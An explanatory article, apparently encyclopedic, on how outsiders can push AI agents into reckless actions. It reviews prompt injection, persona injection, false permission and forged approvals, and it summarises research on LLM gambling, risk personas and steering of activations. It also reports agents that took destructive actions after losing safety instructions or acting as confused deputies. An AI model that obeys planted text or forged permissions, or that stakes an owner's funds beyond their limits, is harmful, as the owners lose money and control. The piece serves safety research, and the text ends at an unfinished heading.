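# Adversarial pressure to make autonomous agents take reckless actions

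## What makes an agent's action reckless, and how an outsider can bring it about

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results. People use agents to write and run code, answer customers, maintain servers and trade assets, often without approving each step. An agent can therefore do things its owner would not have accepted, such as putting most of an account into one asset or deleting the only copy of a database. Sometimes nobody intends this, and sometimes an outsider causes it through what the agent reads, the character it has to play or the conditions it works in. The subject draws on computer security, which studies how outsiders gain control of software, and on the theory of decisions under risk, which studies how much a person should stake on an uncertain result.

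### The agent loop and the principal

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, describes the loop in three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through one of its tools, and observes the outcome. It then begins again. A tool is a program the model can call, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, carries out the calls and returns the results to the model as input. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, the tool's response is added to the conversation as a new message and the model runs again, until it produces a message that ends its turn.

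Apart from its training, an agent gets nearly all its information through one running conversation with several authors. The system prompt contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent, covering its job, its limits and sometimes a persona. (OpenAI calls these developer messages.) User messages contain requests. Tool results contain whatever was in a web page, a price feed or a stranger's email. Memory consists of stored notes, files and summaries that the software later adds back to the conversation.

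The principal is the person or organisation whose instructions and limits the agent is meant to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, recognises three types: Anthropic, the operators who deploy Claude, and the users who talk to it. The principal who matters most in judging recklessness is the owner, meaning the one who set the limits and bears the loss. A user can be the outsider. For example, a customer may legitimately give instructions to a shop's refund agent, but the money it refunds belongs to the shop.

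Both companies rank these authors. OpenAI places its own rules first, then the developer, then the user, and gives tool results and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. Askell and colleagues likewise want Claude to treat instructions inside an email or a search result as information, not as commands. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended.

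### Large stakes and permanent steps

An agent's action is reckless if it exceeds the owner's risk tolerance, meaning how much possible loss the owner accepts in return for a possible gain, or if it ignores a stated or obvious safety limit. Suppose an owner gives an agent $10,000 of cryptocurrency to manage and tells it to keep no more than a fifth in any one coin and to ask before sending funds out of the account. Those rules state part of the owner's risk tolerance. Tolerance depends on the owner, so the same trade can be reckless with one person's pension and acceptable with another's spare cash.

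An action is high-variance if its possible results are spread widely around their average, and irreversible if nobody can undo it without unreasonable expense or effort. These dangers often occur together, but either can occur alone. If an agent puts $9,000 into one volatile cryptocurrency, the results could vary widely, but an owner who notices within the hour can usually sell and recover most of the money. If it sends $50 to a wrong address, there is almost no variance in the result, but the money can't be recovered. Deleting the only copy of a file also has a certain and permanent result.

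The danger of a high-variance action comes from the size of the stake, so reducing the stake reduces the danger. An irreversible action is dangerous because a mistake can't be corrected, and often there is no smaller version of the act to choose instead. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, regard irreversibility as a main difference between agents and chatbots. A filter can stop a chatbot's harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't stop an email that an agent has already sent.

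Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on its circumstances. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent's action crosses into another organisation, the first organisation cannot reverse it alone. They also describe a cancellation window, during which the owner can still withdraw a commitment. A payment with a one-day window becomes irreversible only after that day. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company asks models to favour reversible approaches and minimise irreversible actions, but weighs this against finishing the task quickly and effectively, and a deadline makes speed matter more.

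### A good bet at the wrong size

Thorp (1997) explains in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that finding a favourable bet and deciding how much to stake on it are separate problems. A bettor who correctly identifies favourable bets can still go broke by staking too much on them.

Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads that pays even money: a winner gains the stake, a loser forfeits it. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, analyse this coin. A bettor who stakes 20% of current wealth multiplies it by 1.2 after a win and by 0.8 after a loss. The average gain per bet is 0.6 × 20% − 0.4 × 20%, or 4%. But wealth compounds, so a typical run of bets has 60 wins and 40 losses in every hundred, all multiplied together. For a stake that is a fraction *f* of wealth, typical growth per bet is

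(1 + *f*)^0.6 × (1 − *f*)^0.4 − 1.

At *f* = 0.2 this comes to about 2.0%. At *f* = 0.5 the average gain rises to 10%, while typical growth falls to about −3.3%. The same arithmetic over 100 bets, starting from $100, gives these results:

| Stake per bet | Average gain per bet | Typical growth per bet | Average wealth after 100 bets | Typical wealth after 100 bets | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
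| 20% | 4% | about 2.0% | about $5,050 | about $750 | about 82% |
| 40% | 8% | about −0.2% | about $220,000 | about $78 | about 46% |
| 50% | 10% | about −3.3% | about $1.4 million | about $3 | about 24% |

The averages are so large because a few very lucky runs end with enormous sums. The typical figure is the median, which half of all bettors reach or exceed. For this coin, typical growth is fastest at a stake of 20%, the amount given by a rule called the Kelly criterion, and turns negative above roughly 39%.

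The bettor in the table who stakes half knows the odds exactly and has an advantage on every toss. Only the bettor's appetite for risk has changed, and that is enough to reduce the typical result from $750 to $3. An outsider can therefore ruin a betting agent without lying about the coin, and checking the agent's facts would reveal no errors.

People make this kind of mistake too, even when nobody is pushing them. Haghani and Dewey gave 61 students and young finance professionals $25 each and half an hour to bet on the coin, told them the true odds, and capped winnings at $250. Of the 61 players, 28% went bust and 18 staked everything on a single toss at some point. Many also bet on tails or raised their stakes after losses, which suggests that confusion about chance contributed along with excessive appetite. The experiment still shows that clearly stating the true odds is poor protection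 against ruin.

One objection to using 20% as the yardstick is that typical growth is only one thing an owner might care about. Haghani and Dewey note that the Kelly stake implies more tolerance for risk than most people show. An owner who cared only about the average would want the agent to stake everything every time, which gives an average gain of 20% per bet and a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. Few owners want that, but an agent that took an instruction to maximise expected return literally would do it. The example therefore does not prove that a 50% stake is always reckless. That depends heavily on how much risk the owner will tolerate, which an agent can tell little about from a description of the bet.

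It also shows why losing money is weak evidence of recklessness. A bettor who stakes half still wins the next toss 60% of the time, and a cautious bettor can lose five in a row. Two measures help to separate risk from luck. Position concentration is the share of a portfolio held in its largest asset, so a $10,000 portfolio with $7,000 in one coin has a concentration of 70%. Maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from a peak to a later low, so a portfolio that climbs to $12,000, sinks to $6,000 and recovers has a maximum drawdown of 50%. Concentration measures the exposure the agent chose, whereas drawdown also depends on how the market moved afterwards. A trading agent that loses money on a false price may have stayed within its owner's limits.

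### False facts, a changed appetite and false permission

An outsider can make an agent act recklessly by giving it false information, by changing its goal or how much risk it accepts, or by making it seem that the owner has permitted the action.

False facts leave the owner's aims and limits in place but corrupt what the agent believes. The agent might read a forged news item claiming that a coin is about to double in price, a tampered price feed showing a crash, or a stored note recording a backup that does not exist. False facts arrive most naturally through fetched content, tool results and memory, because the agent relies on these for information. The rankings of authority described above help little, because an agent can decline to obey a web page but cannot do its job without believing some of what it reads. A false fact may also lead to an ordinary wrong decision, such as buying a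 modest amount of the wrong coin, without increasing risk.

Changing an agent's aim or its appetite for risk changes what it does with correct facts, as in the coin example. The most direct ways to do this are through the system prompt and persona text, because developers use them to tell a model how to behave. Askell and colleagues allow operators to give Claude a persona, and an owner who asks for a bold trader has consented to one. Persona injection means giving a model, without its principal's consent, a character whose attitude to risk differs from the principal's. An outsider can also try this through a user message, a web page or a saved memory. A short instruction can have a large effect. In auction experiments in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), telling Claude to seek risk led it to overbid, although the rules gave no reason to overbid at any level of risk tolerance. "Appetite" here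 describes behaviour. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) interprets a risk persona as a strong instruction, which is no evidence of a stable preference inside the model.

Working conditions can also push an agent toward recklessness, without any text about its character or goals. Pressure is any feature of the prompt or surroundings that makes the cautious choice look worse, such as a deadline, a shortage or a threatened loss. Pressure overlaps with false facts when the deadline is invented, but an agent facing a real deadline may understand its situation perfectly and still skip the backup.

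False permission changes what an agent thinks it is allowed to do, without changing its beliefs about the world or its appetite for risk. For example, a message may claim that the owner has raised the 20% cap or that a manager has already approved the transfer. The message may come from a user, a fetched email, another agent or the agent's memory. Reid and colleagues describe a "confused deputy", a privileged agent that acts for an unprivileged one because it believes the request is authorized. They also describe agents that exceed their current authority because the system checked it only when the work began. Askell and colleagues ask for more caution towards messages that loosen Claude's limits than towards messages that tighten them. Following a forged request to go ahead can lose the owner's whole account, whereas following a forged request to be careful usually does the owner little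 harm.

Prompt injection, which means placing instructions where an agent will read and follow them, can serve any of these purposes. It is direct when the attacker writes to the agent and indirect when the instructions are in material the agent fetches, such as a web page. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacked system does what the attacker wanted. Li and colleagues cite InjecAgent, a 2024 test with 1,054 cases of indirect injection, in which attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 24% of the time, or 47% when the attack text was strengthened. GPT-4 is now far out of date, and the test measured whether it carried out the planted action, not whether it would take larger risks in the rest of its work.

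### Attack and accident

An attacker can arrange text or conditions to change what an agent does, but similar conditions can also arise by accident. For example, an attacker may write a false entry into an agent's long-term memory. But Li and colleagues also describe agents that lost a safety instruction, such as one to confirm before acting, with no adversary involved. The instruction disappeared when the software summarised a long conversation to save space, and the agents then took destructive actions.

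Li and colleagues catalogue 40 agent-safety benchmarks (standard tests). Of these, 13 place malicious content in the agent's surroundings, and 4 have a user who asks the agent to do something harmful. Another 8 have no adversary, but the task or its incentives push the agent towards breaking a rule. The other 15 concern interactions between several agents or a model's own tendencies.

Evidence about accidents is relevant to attacks because the model receives much the same input in both cases. If an agent skips its checks when time is short, it may also skip them when a message convincingly claims that time is short, and an attacker who knows of such an accident can imitate its conditions. However, experimenters often write the pressure into the system prompt, where it has the owner's authority, while an outsider may control only a web page, which has none. Developers also train models to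 be suspicious of planted text, and an invented emergency may look fake. These differences suggest that accident rates overstate what an outsider could achieve. But an outsider can try many versions of a message and keep the one that works, so accident rates could also understate it.

The limited direct evidence gives little reason to infer one kind of resistance from the other. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four benchmarks: one with harmful user requests, two with planted instructions, and one with incentive pressure but no adversary. They found no evidence that the four benchmarks ranked the models alike. Their measure of agreement was 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Four benchmarks are too few to establish that the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, but on this evidence, a model's good record under ordinary deadlines is not a reason to trust it to resist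 instructions planted in a stranger's email.

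## A slot machine experiment: choosing the stake and setting a goal

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave language models a game that favours the house, unlike the coin in the previous section, which favoured the bettor. They varied how freely the models could bet and what goal the models were given. They first posted the study in September 2025 and expanded it for NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. Nobody attacks the models in the study, but an outsider might try to change an agent's goal or its freedom to choose stakes.

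### The game and the measures

Each game starts with $100. In every round the model either bets or stops and keeps its balance. A bet has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake; otherwise the stake is lost. A $1 bet returns 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average, a loss of 10%. Varying the stakes cannot make the game profitable on average, so a player who cares only about the average result would stop before the first bet.

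Lee and colleagues tested each model under two betting rules, using the same 32 prompts for each. Under the fixed rule, every bet was $10. Under the variable rule, the model chose any stake from $5 up to its balance. The prompts covered every combination of five optional additions to a plain description of the game: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games for each of the 64 pairings of rule and prompt, or 3,200 games in total.

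The main outcome is bankruptcy, the share of games in which the balance reaches zero. Three further measures describe the betting in a game of *n* rounds:

Betting aggression = (1/*n*) × the sum over all rounds of min(bet ÷ balance, 1)

Loss chasing = rounds after a loss in which the bet went up ÷ all rounds after a loss

Extreme betting = rounds in which the bet was at least half the balance ÷ *n*

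Loss chasing is the habit of continuing to gamble to win back losses, and psychiatrists use it as one criterion for diagnosing gambling disorder. The formula, from the 2025 version, captures this habit only when it leads to larger bets. The other two measures can both rise during a losing run even if the model keeps betting the same amount, since a steady $10 bet is 10% of a $100 balance and 50% of a $20 balance.

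### Fixed and freely chosen stakes

All six models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own stakes.

| Model (release year) | Bankrupt, fixed $10 | Bankrupt, own stake | Average own stake | Average rounds, fixed | Average rounds, own stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (2025) | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
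| Claude-3.5-Haiku (2024) | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (2024) | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B (2024) | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Part of this gap exists because a player betting $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, while a player who can stake everything can lose it all in one. Most fixed-stake games ended well before ten rounds. The raw comparison therefore overstates how much worse the models behaved when they could choose the stake.

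The models also went broke in different ways. Gemini-2.5-Flash often made a large first bet, which alone caused 320 of its 769 bankruptcies. Claude-3.5-Haiku made fairly small bets but played more than 27 rounds on average, in a game where every extra round has an expected loss. Average losses look mild compared with the bankruptcy rates. Gemini went broke in almost half of its games but lost an average of $27 per game, because a few games ended with large winnings.

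After losses, the four models that run on their developers' servers (the GPTs, Gemini and Claude) kept playing in 76–80% of cases, but they seldom chased losses in the narrow sense of raising the bet, doing so after only 7–10% of losing streaks. They raised their bets more often after wins, from 14.5% of the time after a single win to 22% after five in a row.

### A target of the model's own

A second task tested goals more directly. In each round of an investment game the model could take its money and leave, or choose among three risky options:

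- a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake
- a 25% chance of 3.6 times the stake
- a 10% chance of 9 times the stake

All three lose 10% on average and differ only in how widely their results vary. Lee and colleagues ran the game with stakes or stake limits of $10 to $70. They used four prompts: a plain one, one that asked the model to set a target, one that told it to maximise its reward, and one that did both.

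The average bankruptcy rate across the six models was about 19% without a target and about 36% with one. The increase came almost entirely from the four developer-hosted models, whose bankruptcy rate rose by 24.5 percentage points. The combined rate for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B rose by 2 points, which could be due to chance.

The models also moved their targets. With a request to set one, the developer-hosted models raised it during play in roughly a third of games by a strict count, and the two others in about a quarter. This matters because of how targets work in a losing game. Suppose a player with $100 refuses to stop until it has either reached a target of *T* dollars or lost everything, and reaches the target with probability *p*. Its average final balance is then at least *p* × *T*. Since the game loses money on average, that must be less than $100, so

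*p* < 100 ÷ *T*.

A player determined to reach $200 therefore goes broke more than half the time, however it sizes its bets. If it raises the target to $400, that rises to more than three-quarters of the time. The target replaces a rule for when to stop. In one investment game, Claude-3.5-Haiku was down to $66 and reasoned that it needed at least $34 more to get back to $100.

The calculation also gives reason to doubt that this behaviour is irrational. A model that has accepted a target above its balance can reach it only by betting. Much of what looks like compulsive gambling could be a model pursuing a badly chosen target, though its owner would lose the money either way.

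An instruction to maximise reward had no comparable effect in the investment game. For Claude-3.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the two models whose replies were all complete, the bankruptcy rate was 34.2% with the plain prompt, 38.5% with the instruction to maximise reward and 52.8% with the request for a target. One plausible reason is that a model can maximise reward in a losing game by stopping, but has to keep playing to reach a target. In the slot machine experiment, the instruction to maximise reward did increase bankruptcy, and in LLaMA and Gemma it raised the share of the balance staked about as much as the target did. The slot machine's goal prompt also differs between the two versions of the study, with an assigned target of $200 in the 2025 version and a request to choose a target in the later one. The investment game is therefore better evidence about goals that a model sets for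 itself.

### Choosing again after a loss

Lee and colleagues gave both betting rules in the slot machine games the same maximum stake, to remove the arithmetic advantage of small fixed bets. In one group of games the model had to bet a fixed amount, such as $70, and in the other it could bet anything up to that amount. If large stakes caused the bankruptcies, the fixed group should now have done worse.

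With all five additions in the prompt, letting the models choose their stake led to more bankruptcies for all three models tested and at all four maximums. At the $70 maximum, the bankruptcy rate rose from 0% to 40% for GPT-4o-mini, from 2% to 56% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 20% to 62% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each of these rates comes from only 50 games, but a larger comparison on GPT-4o-mini, with 1,600 games under each rule, found gaps of 11 to 18 percentage points at maximums of $30, $50 and $70.

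With the plain prompt, however, the two GPT models never went bankrupt under either rule at any maximum. Freedom to choose the stake was dangerous for them only when the prompt included the added text.

The GPT models also declined many of the $70 games when they could not bet less, which protected them from going broke. Gemini played all 50 games under both rules, so refusals do not affect its results. Under the fixed rule it staked about $65 a round for 2.9 rounds. Under free choice it staked about $48 a round for 5.9 rounds, and went broke three times as often. The gap shrank when Lee and colleagues compared games up to the same total amount staked, so longer play accounts for a large part of the effect. Gemini still went broke more often under free choice. At $100 of total stakes, it had gone broke in 26% of free-choice games and 12% of fixed ones.

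A sequence of four conditions on LLaMA-3.1-8B narrows down the cause. Each condition adds one freedom to the one before.

| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software, at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
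| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Bankruptcy rates barely changed when the model chose its stake only once, or when the maximum stake rose from $70 to $100. They jumped when the model could choose a new stake each round. In that condition, it always bet again after a first loss, and it went bankrupt most often even though it staked the least per round.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from betting again after a loss. The figures support this for LLaMA but don't fully explain why the model bet again. In the first condition, a player who has lost $70 has $30 left, and the software would stake all of it on the next bet. A model that can choose its stake can always continue with a small bet, so it has less reason to stop. The practical consequence for an owner is the same whether the cause is the act of choosing or just the availability of a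 small bet. A maximum on each bet did little to protect this model, because it could lose everything in small amounts. A limit on total losses, enforced outside the model, would have stopped it.

### Giving the odds and giving the answer

Models in this experiment went bust even when they knew the odds, as people did on Haghani and Dewey's coin. The payout and the chance of winning together show that each bet loses 10% on average. Yet in the four models for which Lee and colleagues ran this analysis, bankruptcy under free choice was no lower when the prompt included both numbers. This was partly because those prompts also tended to contain more of the other additions, and bankruptcy rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59% with all five. Among prompts with the same number of additions, bankruptcy rates were about 5 to 8 percentage points lower for those that included both numbers.

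A stronger instruction, which stated that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once maximises expected value, had a larger effect. When models could bet any amount up to $70, it cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 15% to 0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The two GPT models had a rate of zero with or without it. Because the instruction gives both the aim and the best action, these results don't show whether the aim of maximising expected value would be enough alone.

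Examples in the prompt had less effect. Lee and colleagues showed models a sample game played either cautiously or with rising bets. Among the developer-hosted models, only Gemini-2.5-Flash clearly responded, and only when it could choose its stake. It went broke in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the example with rising bets. Both examples contained a bookkeeping error that made winning look too profitable. The error was larger in the example with rising bets, so it may explain some of the difference.

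### Reading and changing the model's internal state

LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B are open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Lee and colleagues used them to look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Their first findings are correlational. They trained a simple statistical model to predict betting from activations, after removing whatever the balance and the round number already predicted. It accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma's betting aggression on the slot machine and about 11% of LLaMA's. Activations also improved predictions of Gemma's risk-taking beyond what the record of play allowed. These predictions might be useful for monitoring, but they do not show that the predictive pattern causes the bets.

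To test for causation, the researchers took the average activations in rounds where the stake was unusually large given the balance and round, and subtracted the average from rounds where it was unusually small. This gave them a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that they could add to or remove from the model's activations during each decision. In Gemma, each one-step increase in the amount added raised the average bet by about 4.6% of the balance, far more than random patterns of the same size did. Removing the pattern reduced the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8%. In LLaMA, removing it reduced the average bet from 21.1% to 15.9%, and adding it at the strongest setting increased betting.

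This is causal evidence that the pattern influences how much these two small models bet, but it falls well short of showing an addiction mechanism. Adding the main direction that Lee and colleagues had derived from their predictions did not change the bets, so a pattern that reveals risk-taking does not necessarily control it. The effect carried over only partly between games. In Gemma, seven of ten planned tests across three gambling tasks came out as predicted, one short of the pass mark set in advance.

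An outsider who can only write text cannot edit activations, but text alone had a large effect. In a separate comparison on Gemma, adding the request to set a target raised the average bet from about 5% of the balance to about 22% and cut the share of decisions to stop from 64% to 6%.

### From the casino to an attack

An attacker could plausibly exploit this effect by asking an agent to pick a target, a request that roughly doubled bankruptcies in the investment game. The request contains no false facts and asks for no forbidden act, so a filter that checks for lies or suspicious commands would probably not block it. The character a model plays may also affect how much risk it takes, which *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) examines with GPT-4.1 at a similar slot machine.

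Still, the experiment differs greatly from an attack on a working agent. The goal was part of the model's own instructions, and nobody tested whether the same sentence would work from a web page or an email. The task was a gambling game in a casino, so some models may have bet because they thought they were supposed to play. An owner with real money would rarely accept these bankruptcies in a game that loses on average, but no owner in the experiment had stated a limit, so the study does not test whether a goal can make a model break an explicit rule.

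The games also lose money on average, which makes it easy to call continued play a mistake. An agent managing investments often faces bets with a positive average return, where stopping at once would also be a mistake. The experiment doesn't measure how a target affects the stakes an agent chooses on favourable bets, where it could most easily justify its choice. The owner usually designs the agent to choose its own stakes, so an attacker would more often exploit that freedom than create it.

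### Newer models

The six models were small or old even when the expanded version appeared. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on models released in 2026, so evidence about newer models comes from different tasks.

On single choices between a gamble and a sure amount, newer models do much better. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini took the gamble on 53.6% of trials in which it was worth less on average than the sure amount. Models in a group including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash did so on between 0.2% and 10%. GPT-4o-mini is one of the slot machine players, so part of what Lee and colleagues measured is probably a weakness that later models have largely lost. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also finds that a simple model of risky choice predicts conversational models less well than models that reason at length before answering.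 At least five of the six slot machine players are conversational.

In November 2026, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues reported a similar trend in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens and measured what guaranteed amount each model considered equally good. GPT-4.1's amount was about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6's was about 9.5, close to the gamble's average value of 10. They attribute the trend to newer models' tendency to calculate expected value. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as it was more cautious and more sensitive to context. Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

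A model that calculates expected value should decline to play the slot machine. On the favourable coin, though, the same calculation leads it to stake everything on every toss. Better arithmetic therefore protects an owner from losing games but may increase the owner's risk when the odds are good. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what an agent does in a longer task.

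The closest test of that kind is *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which simulates betting on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. It gave five models historical data, real bookmakers' odds and a bankroll, and told them to maximise the bankroll's long-term growth. The models made their own forecasts and chose their stakes, but had to place at least one bet, of any size, on each matchday. All five lost money on average, and 6 of the 25 runs ended with nothing. The main reason was that the models' forecasts were worse than the bookmakers'.

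The size of the bets is better evidence of recklessness than the losses are. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 avoided ruin in every run. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage over the market and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season, which was about as close as the rules allowed to not betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for sizing its bets but never used it, and it ended one run by accidentally staking 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

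Grady and colleagues did not run a comparison with fixed stakes or ask any model to set its own target. The better models' restraint suggests that they would do well at the plain slot machine, but it is less clear that they would stop if they had first committed to doubling the money.

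## Personas that raise or lower a model's appetite for risk

Giving a model a goal can change how much risk it takes, and so can asking it to choose as a particular character would, such as a struggling worker or a wealthy retiree. Researchers have mostly measured the effect of characters by writing them into the model's own instructions. There is much less evidence on what happens when an outsider inserts one.

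### How people treat gains and losses

Persona experiments often borrow from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have. They usually take more risk to escape a loss than to add to a gain. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, use four choices that bring out the pattern:

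| Gamble | Sure alternative | What people tend to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | The sure gain |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | The gamble |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | The gamble |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | The sure loss |

The first gamble is worth $3,200 on average, so people who take the sure $3,000 give up $200 to avoid risk. In the second row, they accept an average loss that is $200 larger for a chance of losing nothing. The pattern reverses in the lower two rows because people give small probabilities too much weight.

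Tversky and Kahneman later wrote a formula for how much a gain or loss of *x* dollars matters to someone:

value of a gain = *x*^α

value of a loss = −λ × *x*^β

If the exponents are below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, which makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. The multiplier λ measures how much more losses matter than gains. Typical estimates for people are 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ, so a $100 loss matters 2.25 times as much as a $100 gain. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, all three numbers are 1.

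A persona could work by changing the reference point that separates gains from losses. Someone who has $50 and needs $200 for rent may see any result below $200 as a loss and gamble to avoid one. But the model may also use the persona as a cue for how such a person is expected to behave.

### Rich and poor players

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Sankalp Dubedy had GPT-4.1 (2025) play three slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. In each round the model chose a stake or stopped. A win paid double the stake, but the model did not know the odds. One machine paid out 50% of the time and another 35%. On the third, the chance of winning started at 40% and rose by 5 percentage points after each loss, up to 80%, which rewarded patience. Each persona played 50 sessions on each machine, with at most 50 rounds per session.

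| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds | Average bet, as a share of starting balance | Model's own risk score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth, avoid needless risk | 1.1 | 0.1% | 17.5 |
| Middle | $500 | Grow steadily, manage risk | 7.8 | 4.5% | 40.2 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve its finances | 37.4 | 13.5% | 63.4 |

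Every session with the middle or poor persona lasted longer than the longest session with the rich one. Judging by the counts, the rich persona placed only about 16 bets in 150 sessions, and the poor persona almost never chose to stop. Most of the poor persona's sessions must have ended at the 50-round limit or when the money ran out. It played longer than the other two even on the 35% machine, where each dollar bet loses 30 cents on average.

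Dubedy also reports an effect size of 4.15 between the rich and poor personas in the risk scores the model gave itself, not in its bets. The effect size is the gap between the two average scores divided by the typical spread within each group, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Under the poor persona, higher scores went with smaller bets, so the score is a doubtful measure of appetite for risk.

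The experiment also can't separate the effect of a persona's character from the effects of its wealth and instructions. The poor persona had a two-hundredth of the rich one's money and was told to take risks, while the rich one was told to avoid them. Dubedy acknowledges the difference in wealth but argues that the prompt didn't dictate such long sessions. Both personas still roughly followed their instructions. The results are good evidence that a few lines of text can control how long GPT-4.1 gambles, but weak evidence that the model shares the human pattern described by prospect theory. Giving all three personas the same balance and goal would help isolate the effect of character.

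Dubedy had planned a fourth persona, an explorer who would test the machine systematically, but Microsoft's content filter rejected its prompt. The filter accepted the prompt for the poor persona, which then gambled almost without stopping.

### Personality without instructions about risk

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (March 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the character descriptions did not mention risk. Researchers at the British bank NatWest and University College London gave GPT-4o (2024) lists of adjectives expressing one personality trait, such as openness to experience or conscientiousness, at different strengths. They then asked what guaranteed amount it would accept in place of each of 56 gambles, and fitted the formula above to its answers.

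Without a persona, GPT-4o valued most gambles at close to their average. Personas with greater openness made it take more risk over gains, with a correlation of 0.63 (1 would be perfect). But the personality prompts never made it prefer a gamble to a sure gain of the same average value, nor did they make it cautious about losses in absolute terms. In the older GPT-4-Turbo, greater openness reduced risk-taking over gains overall, so the same description could have opposite effects in two models from the same company.

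Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, also found that the effect depends on the task. They gave two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, 400 character descriptions that varied in age and gender. When asked to divide $10 between a stock fund and government bonds, Llama put $6.51 into stocks for characters in their twenties and $4.31 for those in their fifties. On formal gambles the age difference almost vanished: the fitted exponent for gains was 1.22 for the youngest group and 1.21 for the oldest. The gamble prompts stated each gamble's average value, which may have reduced the character's influence on the answers. Unlike the abstract gambles, the stock question also fits a familiar stereotype about age.

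### One added clause

Newer models respond strongly when the description of a user mentions risk directly. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.6, on everyday choices made on behalf of a described user. The basic description said the user preferred safe options, and all eight models chose the safe option on all 30 questions about risk. Adding one clause, which said the user favoured uncertain outcomes with possible gains over predictable but limited results, raised the share of risky choices by 59 percentage points on average.

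The clause contradicted the cautious preference, which was still in the prompt. An owner's general statement of caution may therefore offer little protection if someone can add a bolder sentence after it. In this test, though, both statements had the same authority, and neither was a firm limit such as a cap on stakes.

The clause also changed choices that had nothing to do with risk. On 16 questions of taste, such as whether to pick a vivid or a plain phone wallpaper, the share of bolder-looking choices rose by 43 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 10 points for Kimi K2.6 to 80 for Gemini 3 Flash, and was 38 for GPT-5.5.

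Ren and colleagues tried to stop this spillover in five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. Stating a definite preference on the unrelated matter, such as a preference for muted colours, almost eliminated it. Stating that the user had no preference worked badly, and between 38% and 76% of 477 test cases still shifted noticeably when the main trait changed. Most models could correctly report that the user had no preference and still choose as though the user had one.

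The spillover can also affect investment choices. The researchers offered the five models a volatile fund and a stable one, told them the brochure colours were random, and varied only those colours. Switching from a cautious to a risk-seeking persona raised the volatile fund's share of choices by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and by 69.5 when it was muted. Three of the five models accounted for most of the difference between these increases. A risk-seeking persona may make an agent's investments depend partly on how funds are presented, which sellers control.

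These were single choices for an imaginary user, with no tools and no money at stake. They show that models readily follow descriptions of risk preference, though imprecisely. They don't show how much an agent would risk over weeks of trading.

### Adding a preference for risk inside the model

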